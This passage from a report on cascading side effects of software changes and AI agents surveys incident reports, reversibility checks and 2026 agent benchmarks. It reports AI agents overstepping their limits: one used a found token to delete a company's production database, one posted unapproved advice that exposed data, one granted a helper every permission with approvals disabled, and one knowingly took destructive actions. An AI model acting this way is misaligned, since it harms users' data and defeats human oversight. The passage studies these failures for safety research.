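Here $w$ is the author's confidence in the entry, up to 1, and $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the size of the cost. Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps $\pi$ that would undo the proposed calls, and gives it the score of its weakest step:

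$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

It blocks the calls if it finds no sequence or if the score is below 0.80. In the coffee machine order, the email would bring the score down to 0, however good the other compensations were. But because the score is a minimum, shortfalls don't add up across steps, and ten steps that each score 0.81 pass as easily as one.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six models in three domains. Mean task reward improved in only 8 of the 18 model-domain combinations. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models but fell for the two strongest. The losses in retail were larger, and gpt-oss-120B's mean reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked many returns and exchanges because of their external effects, though customers often have good reason to request them.

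Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to tier 1, which contains no airline tools, so it blocked almost every change. A small model's reward on airline tasks rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full version. They warn that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless. The results therefore don't show that POLAR is safer than a program that blocks nearly everything.

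POLAR does distinguish between having a compensation and affecting the outside world, because tier 5 scores 0 even if an apology exists. But someone has to know about the external effect and record it. Reserving coffee machines has an exact inverse, so POLAR would give it a high tier 1 score and approve it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that POLAR can wrongly allow a tool that has an entry marking it as reversible but lacks the one marking it as irreversible.

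### Effects that nobody declared

None of these tools would detect the twenty machines. SagaLLM's dependency graph contains the operations in the plan, and RAC's log contains the agent's own tool calls, so neither includes the purchasing system's order. An idempotency key stops the agent from reserving the machines twice, but one reservation is enough to trigger the purchase.

Language models can fill some gaps. RAC uses one to find missing compensations, and POLAR's design includes a prompt that drafts entries from a tool's documentation. A person must approve these entries before they count. Kang and colleagues didn't use this prompt in their tests. Documentation may well mention that a tool sends email, but it is much less likely to mention the purchasing system, because software that publishes events is written without reference to its subscribers.

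The closest thing to discovery is a check, recommended by arc42, that compares the records of different services for unexplained discrepancies. It could catch a charge without an order, or a refund without a charge. The purchase of the twenty machines would probably pass, because there is a reason for it in the records. Two machines were available, and the rule is to buy more when there are fewer than three. To connect the purchase with the cancelled order, someone would have to ask what the stock level would have been without that order.

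## Incident reports of small changes with wide consequences

Engineers seldom trace all the effects of an ordinary change, but after a serious outage they work back from the damage to the change that started it. Some companies publish their findings, often with times to the minute. Although most of the changes in these reports came from people or ordinary automation, and only a few recent ones from AI agents, the reports are the best available record of how far a small change can spread through real systems and whether undoing it ends the harm.

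### A package that thousands of projects needed

npm is a public registry from which programmers download packages of JavaScript code. Packages rely on other packages, so installing one often means downloading many. In March 2016, a programmer who had lost a dispute over the name of one of his packages removed it from the registry, together with 272 others. One of these was left-pad, eleven lines of code that pad a piece of text to a given length.

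Removing left-pad changed nothing in anyone's project, but projects got an error the next time they tried to download it from the registry. Shortly after 2:30 PM, npm, the company that ran the registry, began to observe hundreds of failures per minute, and many thousands of projects were affected. Some depended on left-pad only through a chain of other packages. Two popular programming tools, Babel and Atom, relied on a package called line-numbers, which relied on left-pad.

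Within ten minutes, another programmer published an identical copy under the same name, which was a kind of compensating transaction. The errors continued because the copy was version 1.0.0 and line-numbers specifically required version 0.0.3. The registry's rules didn't allow anyone to republish a removed version, so npm restored the original from a backup. This ended the disruption about two and a half hours after it began.

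Every package lists the packages it needs, so npm could have counted left-pad's dependents within the registry before letting anyone remove it. npm announced afterwards that it would make a version harder to remove if the removal would break other packages. That count would have missed private projects, but it would have been enough to distinguish left-pad from a package nobody used. An impact measure that looks only at the registry's own contents would score the two removals the same, since each deletes one entry and is equally hard to reverse.

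### One file on millions of machines

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensors small files that describe new patterns of attack and contain only settings, no program code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released one of these files at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the file crashed Windows computers around the world, over 8.5 million of them according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).

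The crash happened because a definition written in February allowed patterns of this type to use 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every earlier pattern accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor had never tried to read it. One of the new patterns required a particular value. When the sensor tried to read the missing input, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed the operating system.

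CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes several checks that missed the mismatch between the number of inputs the new file expected and the number the sensor supplied. The automated tests used twelve fixed cases, all of which accepted any value for the 21st input. A separate program validated each new file, but it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. Four earlier patterns of the same type had gone out between March and April without trouble, which increased the company's trust in the process. The dependency lay entirely within CrowdStrike's own software, and on the day of the outage the company wrote a check that compares the two counts. This dependency was much easier to discover than one involving a purchasing system in another department would be.

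Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but it didn't repair those that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online. (The usual variation from week to week is about 1%, so this was close to normal.)

CrowdStrike sent one file to millions of computers, and each computer crashed independently of the others. The cascade began only when airlines and hospitals could no longer use the machines their work relied on. These two kinds of spread call for different precautions. A staged rollout, in which a few computers get the file first, would have limited how many computers received it, and CrowdStrike introduced one afterwards. Staged rollouts are less effective against a chain of effects that takes hours to appear.

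A change to database permissions led to an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. According to the company's account of November 18, 2025, quoted by the programmer Willison, the change made a database query return duplicate entries for a file that helps recognize bots, and the file doubled in size. Another process copied the file to every machine in the network, where the software failed because the file exceeded its size limit. The immediate effect of the change was on who could read what. To predict the outage from that, an engineer would have had to know about the query, the file and the size limit.

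### A worm in the same registry

These were accidents. An attack can spread along the same connections, but somebody has chosen the starting point and designed the change to travel.

In September 2025, a self-replicating program called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. When it reached a developer's account, it published infected versions of other packages the account controlled. Developers who installed these versions could then spread it through their own packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages that month.

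Removing a package caused the harm in the left-pad case, but here it was part of the remedy. Removal stopped new downloads, but the people affected still had to find the copies that developers had already installed and replace the login details that the program had taken. The routes by which the program could spread were again on record, in the lists of who maintained each package and which packages relied on it. But because the program searched for those routes, how far it spread doesn't show how far a careless edit to the same package would have gone.

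### An address deleted by its own maintenance system

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the October 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, to two copies of an automatic program called an Enactor, rather than to a change made by a person. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services use. To connect to it, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One part of AWS's software regularly draws up new plans for what the directory should contain, and the Enactors put these plans into effect. AWS runs three Enactors so that the work can continue if one fails.

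Just before midnight Pacific time on October 19, the following happened in AWS's region in Northern Virginia:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, began to apply it, and got held up.
2. Meanwhile the planning software produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the latest.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
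4. The second Enactor finished by deleting plans that were many generations old. The plan now in force was one of them.

This left DynamoDB's main address in the region with an empty entry and the records so inconsistent that no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers had to make the repair by hand. Each step was routine on its own, and a reviewer who approved the steps separately would have seen an old plan applied after a check and an obsolete one deleted. The failure was a combined effect, one of the four kinds of effect that a footprint measure can miss.

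The engineers restored the directory entry at 2:25 AM, two hours and 37 minutes after it became empty, but most of the outage happened after that.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | The address goes missing and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers restore the address |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and begin to restart the system that manages servers |
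| 5:28 AM | That system has recovered, but a backlog of network settings remains |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 10:36 AM | Network settings reach new machines at normal speed |
| 2:20 PM | AWS declares the event over |

The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and relies on DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually ran out. Running virtual machines kept working, but AWS couldn't start new ones on servers without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out before they finished, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it, and its engineers tried several things before they limited the incoming work and restarted parts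 of the system to empty the queues.

New machines could start again by 5:28 AM, but their network settings arrived late because of the backlog. Load balancers, which distribute requests among machines, test whether each machine is healthy. Some tests failed only because the settings were missing, so the load balancers repeatedly took healthy machines out of service and put them back after the next test. This activity slowed the testing system and set off an automatic failover, a safety mechanism that in this case removed even more capacity. Switching off the failover brought the machines back.

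Some effects lasted beyond the official end of the outage. Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose login credentials have expired. It had started replacements that couldn't finish without new machines, so AWS didn't restore the last affected clusters until 4:05 AM on October 21, more than 28 hours after the first failure. For about the first hour and a half, some Redshift customers in every AWS region were also unable to run queries, because a defect made the service look up their user groups in Northern Virginia.

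Someone who knew the design could have predicted that losing DynamoDB would stop the lease renewals. The deletion of the address was harder to predict because it depended on one Enactor being delayed for just long enough, an interaction AWS describes as unlikely. An inaction rollout would have predicted the deletion only if the simulation reproduced that delay, and a simulator that always runs the Enactors at their usual speed would not.

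The three accidents with complete timelines differ most in how long the harm lasted after someone had removed its cause.

| Accident | Cause removed after | Harm mostly over after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad | about 2.5 hours | about 2.5 hours | 1 |
| CrowdStrike | 1.3 hours | about 10 days | about 190 |
| AWS | 2.6 hours | 14.5 hours | 5.5 |

The ratio depends on what the cause left behind. A project that failed to install left-pad was undamaged and succeeded at the next attempt. A computer that had crashed needed repair. The AWS outage created a backlog that then kept the system from recovering.

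### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes a pattern behind many outages that look different. In a metastable failure, something temporary overloads a system, and the overload then sustains itself after the trigger has gone.

A brief fault can leave a server overloaded after the fault is over. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests per second and users send it 80. If a request gets no answer in time, the user's software sends it again, up to two more times. A fault briefly stops the server, and requests pile up. When the server resumes, it starts with the oldest requests, but the software that sent them has stopped waiting and sent new copies. Because the answers come too late, each request is sent three times, which raises the load to 240 requests per second. The queue never clears, and users get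 almost no answers even though they still want only 80 per second.

In this example, the server can recover by itself only if users send fewer than about 33 requests per second, because three times 33 is just under its capacity. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) calls a system stable below such a threshold and vulnerable above it. A vulnerable system may work normally for years, but a large enough disturbance can cause a failure from which it can't recover by itself.

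Operators run systems in the vulnerable range on purpose because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, answers 90% of requests, the same database can support 3,000 per second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, including a few where the description left some doubt. Undetected bugs and engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations, made up about 45% of the triggers. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by rejecting requests, and the outages most often lasted between four and ten hours. AWS doesn't use the term for its 2025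 outage, which came after the study, but the collapse of its server-management system fits the description closely. Restoring the address removed the trigger, but retries kept the system overloaded.

The same action can have very different consequences, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge an action by its size. In the example, a server restart of a few seconds is harmless when users send 30 requests per second, but may cause an outage of several hours when they send 80. The difference is the load, which an agent may have no reason to check.

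Inaction rollouts could detect the difference if the simulations include queues and retries, since the server would recover in one and stay overloaded in the other. Relative reachability might still give a low score if the agent is allowed to reject requests, because the agent could then restore the server.

Bronson and colleagues say metastable failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Prediction has improved somewhat since then. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulators and emulated services to predict the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable. The paper demonstrates this on a simple example, and an engineer has to build and refine the model. The model can be used to estimate how much disturbance the system can currently absorb, which is more useful to know than whether a particular action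 will cause an outage.

### Agents that delete and agents that advise

In the most widely reported accident with an AI agent in 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The accident happened in April and was mostly not a cascade. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the volume that held the database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that the same call also removed the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

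Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. The agent deleted the database while trying to fix an unrelated problem. Its token gave access to the whole account, far more than the work required, and the old interface it used carried out deletions immediately, although Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them. The deletion triggered one automatic step, which made the backups look unavailable. Railway later recovered all the data and added the 48-hour delay to the interface.

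Here the agent itself destroyed something large. A measure that counts commands would score this as 1, but any measure that looks at what the command deleted would score it high, without tracing a chain of events. The harm was also easy to foresee, since the command was called "volumeDelete". Better permissions and a delay address this kind of accident well, but they would do little about an agent that assigns a laptop it is authorized to assign.

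An incident at Meta in March 2026 is closer to a true cascade, and its main link was a person. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an AI agent to analyze it. According to The Information, which saw an internal incident report, the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, employees could see company and user data that they were not authorized to see. Meta rated the incident at its second-highest severity level and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

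The agent's only direct effect was one forum post. In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question, and that further checks by the engineer who acted on the answer would have prevented the incident. This correctly describes who changed what, but employees ask technical questions on a forum in order to act on the answers, so someone was likely to follow the advice. An impact measure that leaves out people's actions would score this post the same as a correct answer. Deleting the post would have stopped other people from following it, but it wouldn't have closed the access that the engineer had already opened.

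Amazon described a similar chain that month. It said one of several disruptions to its shopping site occurred because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent "inferred from an outdated internal wiki" (Fortune, 2026). That chain began before the agent did anything, when somebody left an old page in place. Amazon added that none of the incidents involved code written by AI.

Public evidence of an agent setting off a purely technical cascade is weaker. Futurism relays network engineer Sayali Patil's account of agents that restart a server to fix a slow connection while three other services depend on it during a traffic surge. The restart does more damage than the slow connection did. This is very plausible and resembles the trigger of a metastable failure, but the account includes no company name, date or measurements.

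### Orders and earthquakes

Physical supply chains had cascades long before software did. One of the best known is the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in what customers buy cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain.

A small change can have wide consequences without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory each keep one week's sales in stock. Every week, each orders the amount it has just sold, plus or minus whatever brings its stock to the new level of sales. Deliveries arrive before the next week starts. Customers have been buying 100 units a week, and from week 2 they buy 110.

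| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory orders materials for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

In week 2, the shop replaces the 110 units it has sold and adds 10 to its stock, so it orders 120. The wholesaler takes this as a 20-unit rise in sales and orders 140. The increase doubles at each stage, so a 10% rise in customer purchases becomes an 80% rise in the factory's order for materials. A week later, that order falls to 60, although customers are still buying more than before.

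Suppose customers go back to 100 units in week 3. The shop then orders 90 and the wholesaler only 60. Reversing the original change sends a second wave after the first, in the opposite direction, without cancelling it. An agent that places a large order by mistake and corrects it the following week could cause both waves among its suppliers. If it cancels the order before anyone has responded, neither wave starts. Someone who knew every firm's ordering rule could easily predict the effect, but each firm normally sees only the orders it receives.

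*Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), by the economists Carvalho, Nirei, Saito and Tahbaz-Salehi, measured how the shock of Japan's March 2011 earthquake and tsunami spread between firms. The disaster devastated part of the northeast that produced about 5% of the country's output. The economists used a credit-reporting agency's records of which firms supplied which. Among firms outside the disaster area, they compared those that had suppliers or customers inside it with those that had no such close connection, before and after the earthquake.

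Sales growth at the directly connected firms fell by roughly three to four percentage points relative to the comparison group. Some of these firms had lost a supplier and others had lost a buyer. The disruption also reached firms two or more links away, but affected them less. The economists then included these connections in a model of the whole economy and estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's real GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year.

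The earthquake hit firms regardless of how badly their trading partners would suffer, so comparing connected and unconnected firms comes close to an experiment. The economists also included connected firms that suffered no loss, which an incident report would never do. But the estimates describe how an enormous shock spread, and they don't give the odds that a missed delivery or a mistaken order at one firm will affect any other firm.

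### Missing denominators

The software incidents can't be used to estimate those odds either, because people write incident reports only when something has gone badly wrong. AWS promises a public summary only when an event has "broad and significant customer impact". There is no public record of the many times an Enactor was slow and nothing happened.

Huang and colleagues found that metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade. This is a share of outages, and calculating the risk per change would also require knowing how many changes were made. Suppose a company has ten severe outages in a year, and each began with a small configuration change. If its engineers made a million such changes that year, one in 100,000 led to a severe outage, but if they made a thousand, one in a hundred did. The ten incident reports would look the same in both cases, but the company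 could reasonably let an agent make such changes alone only in the first case.

Reports also miss cascades that nobody notices. A website outage attracts attention within minutes, but an employee's loss of a clearance level or a warehouse's purchase of twenty too many coffee machines may never prompt an investigation. Public reports therefore overrepresent fast, visible breakdowns and probably underrepresent slow errors in records that look normal. This bias works in the opposite direction from the first, so it is unclear whether reports overstate or understate how common cascades are.

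Hindsight distorts judgments about what someone could have known. Once an engineer has traced CrowdStrike's outage to a mismatch between the numbers 20 and 21, comparing them seems an obvious precaution. Before the outage, it was one of a great many comparisons that nobody had made, and nearly all of them would have found nothing.

The companies that write the reports also have reasons to prefer some explanations. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, deleted and recreated a system that customers used in December 2025, and that the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed a person's mistake in setting access rights, and said that the event affected one service in one region and could have happened with any tool. The two accounts may both be true, since the agent could only delete what its access rights allowed. Whether the incident counts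 as one caused by an AI agent depends on whether the deletion or the access settings are treated as the cause.

To estimate how often small actions cascade, researchers would have to sample ordinary changes and track the effects of each one, whether or not anything broke.

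## Benchmarks of whether language-model agents foresee cascades

Unlike incident reports, benchmarks also count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure different side effects of language-model agents. SABENCH counts the agent's own unauthorized writes. VeriHarm-Bench checks for one kind of damage in the files an agent leaves behind. World of Workflows, the test environment built on ServiceNow, checks whether a company policy was still intact after the platform's automatic rules had reacted. Of the three, only World of Workflows tests agents on real cascades, and agents very rarely passed it.

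### Unauthorized writes

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a starting state, a goal and a list of the writes that the user has authorized. A fixed program, the oracle, scores each run:

1. It collects every successful write from the agent's tool calls and ignores reads and failed calls.
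2. It replays these writes on the starting state and checks whether the result meets the goal.
3. It removes the authorized writes from the collection. Whatever remains is "collateral damage".

Collateral damage is $W \setminus A$, where $W$ is the set of writes the agent made and $A$ is the set of authorized writes. The only unlisted write the oracle allows is marking an email as read while doing something else with it, such as replying.

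Each task contains one of four kinds of trap. Eleven models attempted each task once, for 2,211 runs in total. They reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorized write in 15.2%.

| Trap | Example of a request | Example of a violation | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, when she has sent two | forwarding one without asking which | 38.8% |
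| Overreach | reply to a customer about an outage | also commenting on a linked internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | reply to the latest request | replying to an older or similar email | 7.8% |
| Cascade | move a review to 11am | sending new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

The 6.5% on cascade tasks counts only the agent's own writes, not their downstream effects. In the example, the agent sends the invitations itself. In another cascade task, a client complains by email and the user asks for a reply. Four of the eleven models also added a comment to a linked support ticket, another extra write by the agent. The oracle starts with the agent's own writes and only removes entries, so it couldn't count an automatic reaction even if one occurred. An agent that assigned asset D to User X as instructed would get a perfect score.

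SABENCH is more useful for measuring over-broad action. The rate of unauthorized writes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both models reached the goal in most runs. The rate was 9.4% when the target stood alone, 22.1% when it was part of a series or thread, and 21.0% when related items were spread over several tools. This difference matters for cascades because an extra write is more likely to trigger further effects where many things are connected.

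Three people checked a sample of 106 writes without seeing the oracle's verdicts. A majority gave a clear answer on 78 of them, and that answer matched the oracle's verdict on 72. The oracle flagged the other six, which the majority considered authorized, so it is somewhat strict.

The researchers also told three models to stop and ask before any write that would reach outsiders or change something the user hadn't named. This cut the share of runs with unauthorized writes by 52% to 71%, but the models reached the goal 13 to 17 percentage points less often. Asking works when the user knows the answer, such as which email to forward. It would help less with a cascade, because a user who asks an agent to assign a laptop may not know about the clearance rule either.

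### Policies that automatic rules break

World of Workflows has 234 tasks of four kinds.

| Kind of task | Number | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic task | 50 | instructions and constraints | carry out about 13 actions |
| Constraint understanding | 50 | a finished sequence of actions | name the broken constraint and the action responsible |
| Audit prediction | 67 | one to five actions | list the database changes that follow |
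| Action prediction | 67 | a list of database changes | name the actions behind them |

The constraints are ten company policies. For example, nobody should have more than three active incidents at a time, and nobody should have the same role as their manager. The platform doesn't enforce these policies. Domain experts studied its rules and workflows, then designed sequences of permitted actions that would lead to a violation.

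Gupta and colleagues report two success rates for the agentic tasks. The first is the share of tasks in which the agent reached the goal or correctly reported that it was impossible. The second also requires that no constraint was broken. They ran each model under two conditions. In one, the agent saw only its tools' responses, such as a message confirming an assignment. In the other, it also received the audit log after each action, which included changes made by background workflows.

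| Model | Goal reached, tool responses only | No constraint broken, tool responses only | Goal reached, with audit logs | No constraint broken, with audit logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With tool responses only, the models broke a constraint in 69% to 91% of the tasks in which they reached the goal. The samples are small, with only 50 tasks built from ten templates, and GPT-5.1's sevenfold improvement is a rise from one task to seven. But all four models improved with the logs, so it is fairly certain that the logs help.

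Subtracting the second success rate from the first gives the share of tasks in which the agent reached the goal but broke a constraint. Averaged over the four models, this was 24.5% without the logs and 23.5% with them. The logs therefore added successes without a violation, but they hardly changed how often an agent reached its goal at the expense of a policy. (Individual tasks may have moved in both directions. Some violations may have disappeared while some earlier failures became successes with a violation.)

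### Missing information and missing reasoning

With the logs, agents succeeded without a violation 18.5% of the time on average, up from 5%, so missing information explains part of the problem. But the agents could have found some of it themselves. Their 108 tools included several for reading records, and an agent can look up a user's clearance before each assignment. Gupta and colleagues found that agents generally didn't try to reason about violations or reverse them, and took fewer steps than the reference solutions.

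Audit logs also arrive only after the action, so an agent can use them to adjust its next step but not to foresee the cascade it has just started. The condition with logs therefore tests whether agents notice cascades, which is easier than foreseeing them. Agents still lost track of users and incidents as changes accumulated, and sometimes considered a task complete after a workflow had reversed it. Some tasks were impossible to complete without breaking a constraint. The instructions asked agents to report such tasks, but no model recognized any of them.

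The constraint understanding tasks help to separate information from reasoning, because the model only has to explain what has already happened. Across the 50 sequences, models named the right constraint and action in 4% to 6% of cases from tool responses, and in 24% to 42% with audit logs. For single trajectories, the results were 70% to 80% with logs and 10% to 20% without. Gupta and colleagues say the models were usually accurate when a sequence broke only one constraint, but struggled when it broke several. Logs averaged 109,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for sequences that broke several constraints, and 53,000 for the others.

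This suggests that models from late 2025 could trace a violation to its cause when they had the evidence and there wasn't too much of it, but not reliably over long records. Newer models may well have improved, since the task depends on general skill at reading and keeping track of information.

Neither condition showed agents the rules, and better reading can't reveal a rule they haven't seen. The most informative addition to the experiment would be a third condition that gives agents the text of the relevant rules. If agents still broke constraints in that condition, the cause would be poor reasoning or carelessness.

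Many failures were unrelated to cascades. Even with audit logs, the models failed to reach the goal in 42% to 68% of the agentic tasks. The Claude models sometimes misused tools or produced output that the test software couldn't read.

### Predicting the audit log

Audit prediction is the most direct test of foresight. The model receives a sequence of actions, descriptions of the tools and database tables, and some worked examples, but again no rules. It has to list every field that will change, with the old and new values. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of distinct changes that were predicted or occurred. If ten fields change and the model predicts six changes, four of them correctly, the two incorrect predictions bring the total to twelve, and the score is 4/12, or 33%.

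GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both averaged 22%. A model that predicted only the agent's own write in the asset example would score 25%, because that write was one of four changes. Scores fell from 22–32% for a single action to 13–15% for sequences of five. On average, models predicted the complete log correctly in 5–9% of cases.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted far too few changes. Models tended to miss, for example, that creating an incident also adds entries to a table of performance metrics. Gemini 3 Pro predicted about the right number of changes, but many of its predictions were wrong. All three models scored above 50% on actions that manage users, but poorly on those involving knowledge articles or catalog items.

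The scoring is strict enough to understate how well the models predict changes. A prediction counts as correct only if the table, field, old value and new value all match. If a model writes "0" where the log has "False", it is scored as missing one change and adding a wrong one. Action prediction has a similar problem. Models named the right tool in 78% to 82% of cases but got the whole action right in only 18% to 28%. When they got a user's identifier wrong, they had usually given the username instead of the platform's internal code.

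Gupta and colleagues interpret this confusion as a failure to represent users as entities with properties and relationships, but they also allow for a simpler explanation, that models prefer the more readable format. Their other two diagnoses concern cascades more directly. They conclude that models lack a working representation of how the system changes from one state to the next, and that models choose each action for its immediate success without following its consequences through several steps.

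The evidence doesn't fully support the first diagnosis. A model might have information about ServiceNow's default behavior, but it has none about a workflow that the researchers wrote themselves. The scores do show that general knowledge wasn't enough to predict how one installation would react. An agent newly deployed at a company would have the same difficulty.

The models tested are about a year old, so we can't tell from these results how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would perform. Stronger reasoning should help most with long logs and with deciding what to look up, and least with undocumented rules, unless the agent also experiments to find them.

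### Coding agents that succeed harmfully

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARM-BENCH*, tested coding agents that work through a command line. In one task, the user wants a script that appends the contents of one file to another and renumbers the lines. Running the script repeatedly must not add the same text twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file after copying it. The result was correct, but the user lost the contents of a file that nobody had asked the agent to change.

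They call this harmful success and built the benchmark by searching for it. An agent first carried out an ordinary programming task. Another language model then reworded the task slightly, making it vaguer or giving the agent more freedom, and wrote a program to detect a particular kind of harm. If the agent completed the new version and caused the harm, the task became a candidate. Otherwise the model revised its attempt, up to five versions in all. The search succeeded for 64% or 71% of task-agent pairs, depending on which model did the rewording. Language-model judges then rated the 1,046 candidates, and the 150 best became the benchmark.

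Four stronger agents that had played no part in the search then attempted these tasks.

| Agent | Task completed | Completed with the harm | Completed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

The scoring method suits cascades better than SABENCH's. The harm test examines the final state of the files and settings, so it could detect damage that another program caused. But it checks for only one kind of harm per task, and can detect it only if it remains when the run ends, after at most ten minutes. Agents caused most of the harms directly, by deleting data, changing files outside the task's scope, or giving too many people access. An agent could have foreseen these harms by rereading its own script.

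Chen and colleagues also asked people to review 25 of the selected tasks. A majority of the reviewers judged 21 of them valid, meaning the request was realistic, the harm was unintended and the test detected it correctly. If the rest of the benchmark is similar, about one task in six is flawed.

### Side effects in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on how the company tested the model, includes a test in simulated workplace applications, such as email, project management and sales software. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each has a safe solution. OpenAI tested the models with and without a policy that tells the agent when to ask the user for approval.

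| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The large improvement from one model to the next is another reason not to treat the World of Workflows results as current. But these categories describe what the agent did, and the results don't show whether agents can predict how other systems will react. The figures also don't apply to the latest models, which are described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026).

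OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, let the new model take that turn, and had a monitoring model flag misbehavior. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags, about one in 1,600 tasks, for behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. Unlike the other tests, this one samples ordinary work, so the flags can be compared with the total number of tasks, which incident reports don't include. However, it counts only bad decisions by the agent, not permitted actions that turn out badly.

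In one flagged case, a user asked for an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, fix them and merge the results. GPT-6 Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it. The monitor flagged the permissions, but the simulation, in which another language model produced the tools' responses, did not cover what the helper might do in the following hours.

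According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5 sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and analysis of its internal activity indicated that it was aware of crossing a line. Better foresight wouldn't prevent such actions, because the model already recognizes that it shouldn't take them.

### Trap tasks, one platform and interested testers

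Failure rates in these benchmarks are much higher than should be expected in ordinary work, because experts designed the World of Workflows sequences to break constraints and VeriHarm-Bench contains only tasks on which some agent had already caused harm. VeriHarm-Bench's 58% average rate of harmful success means that stronger agents often cause harm on tasks where weaker ones did, but it is not an estimate of how often coding agents cause harm on the tasks people give them.

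In World of Workflows, the instructions also specify the order of the agent's actions. If a task says to give an asset to one user and then transfer it to another, the agent is not allowed to give it directly to the second user. Gupta and colleagues chose this rule because such steps could happen at different times in a real company. But following the instructions may require the agent to start the cascade, so the tasks partly measure whether it will depart from them.

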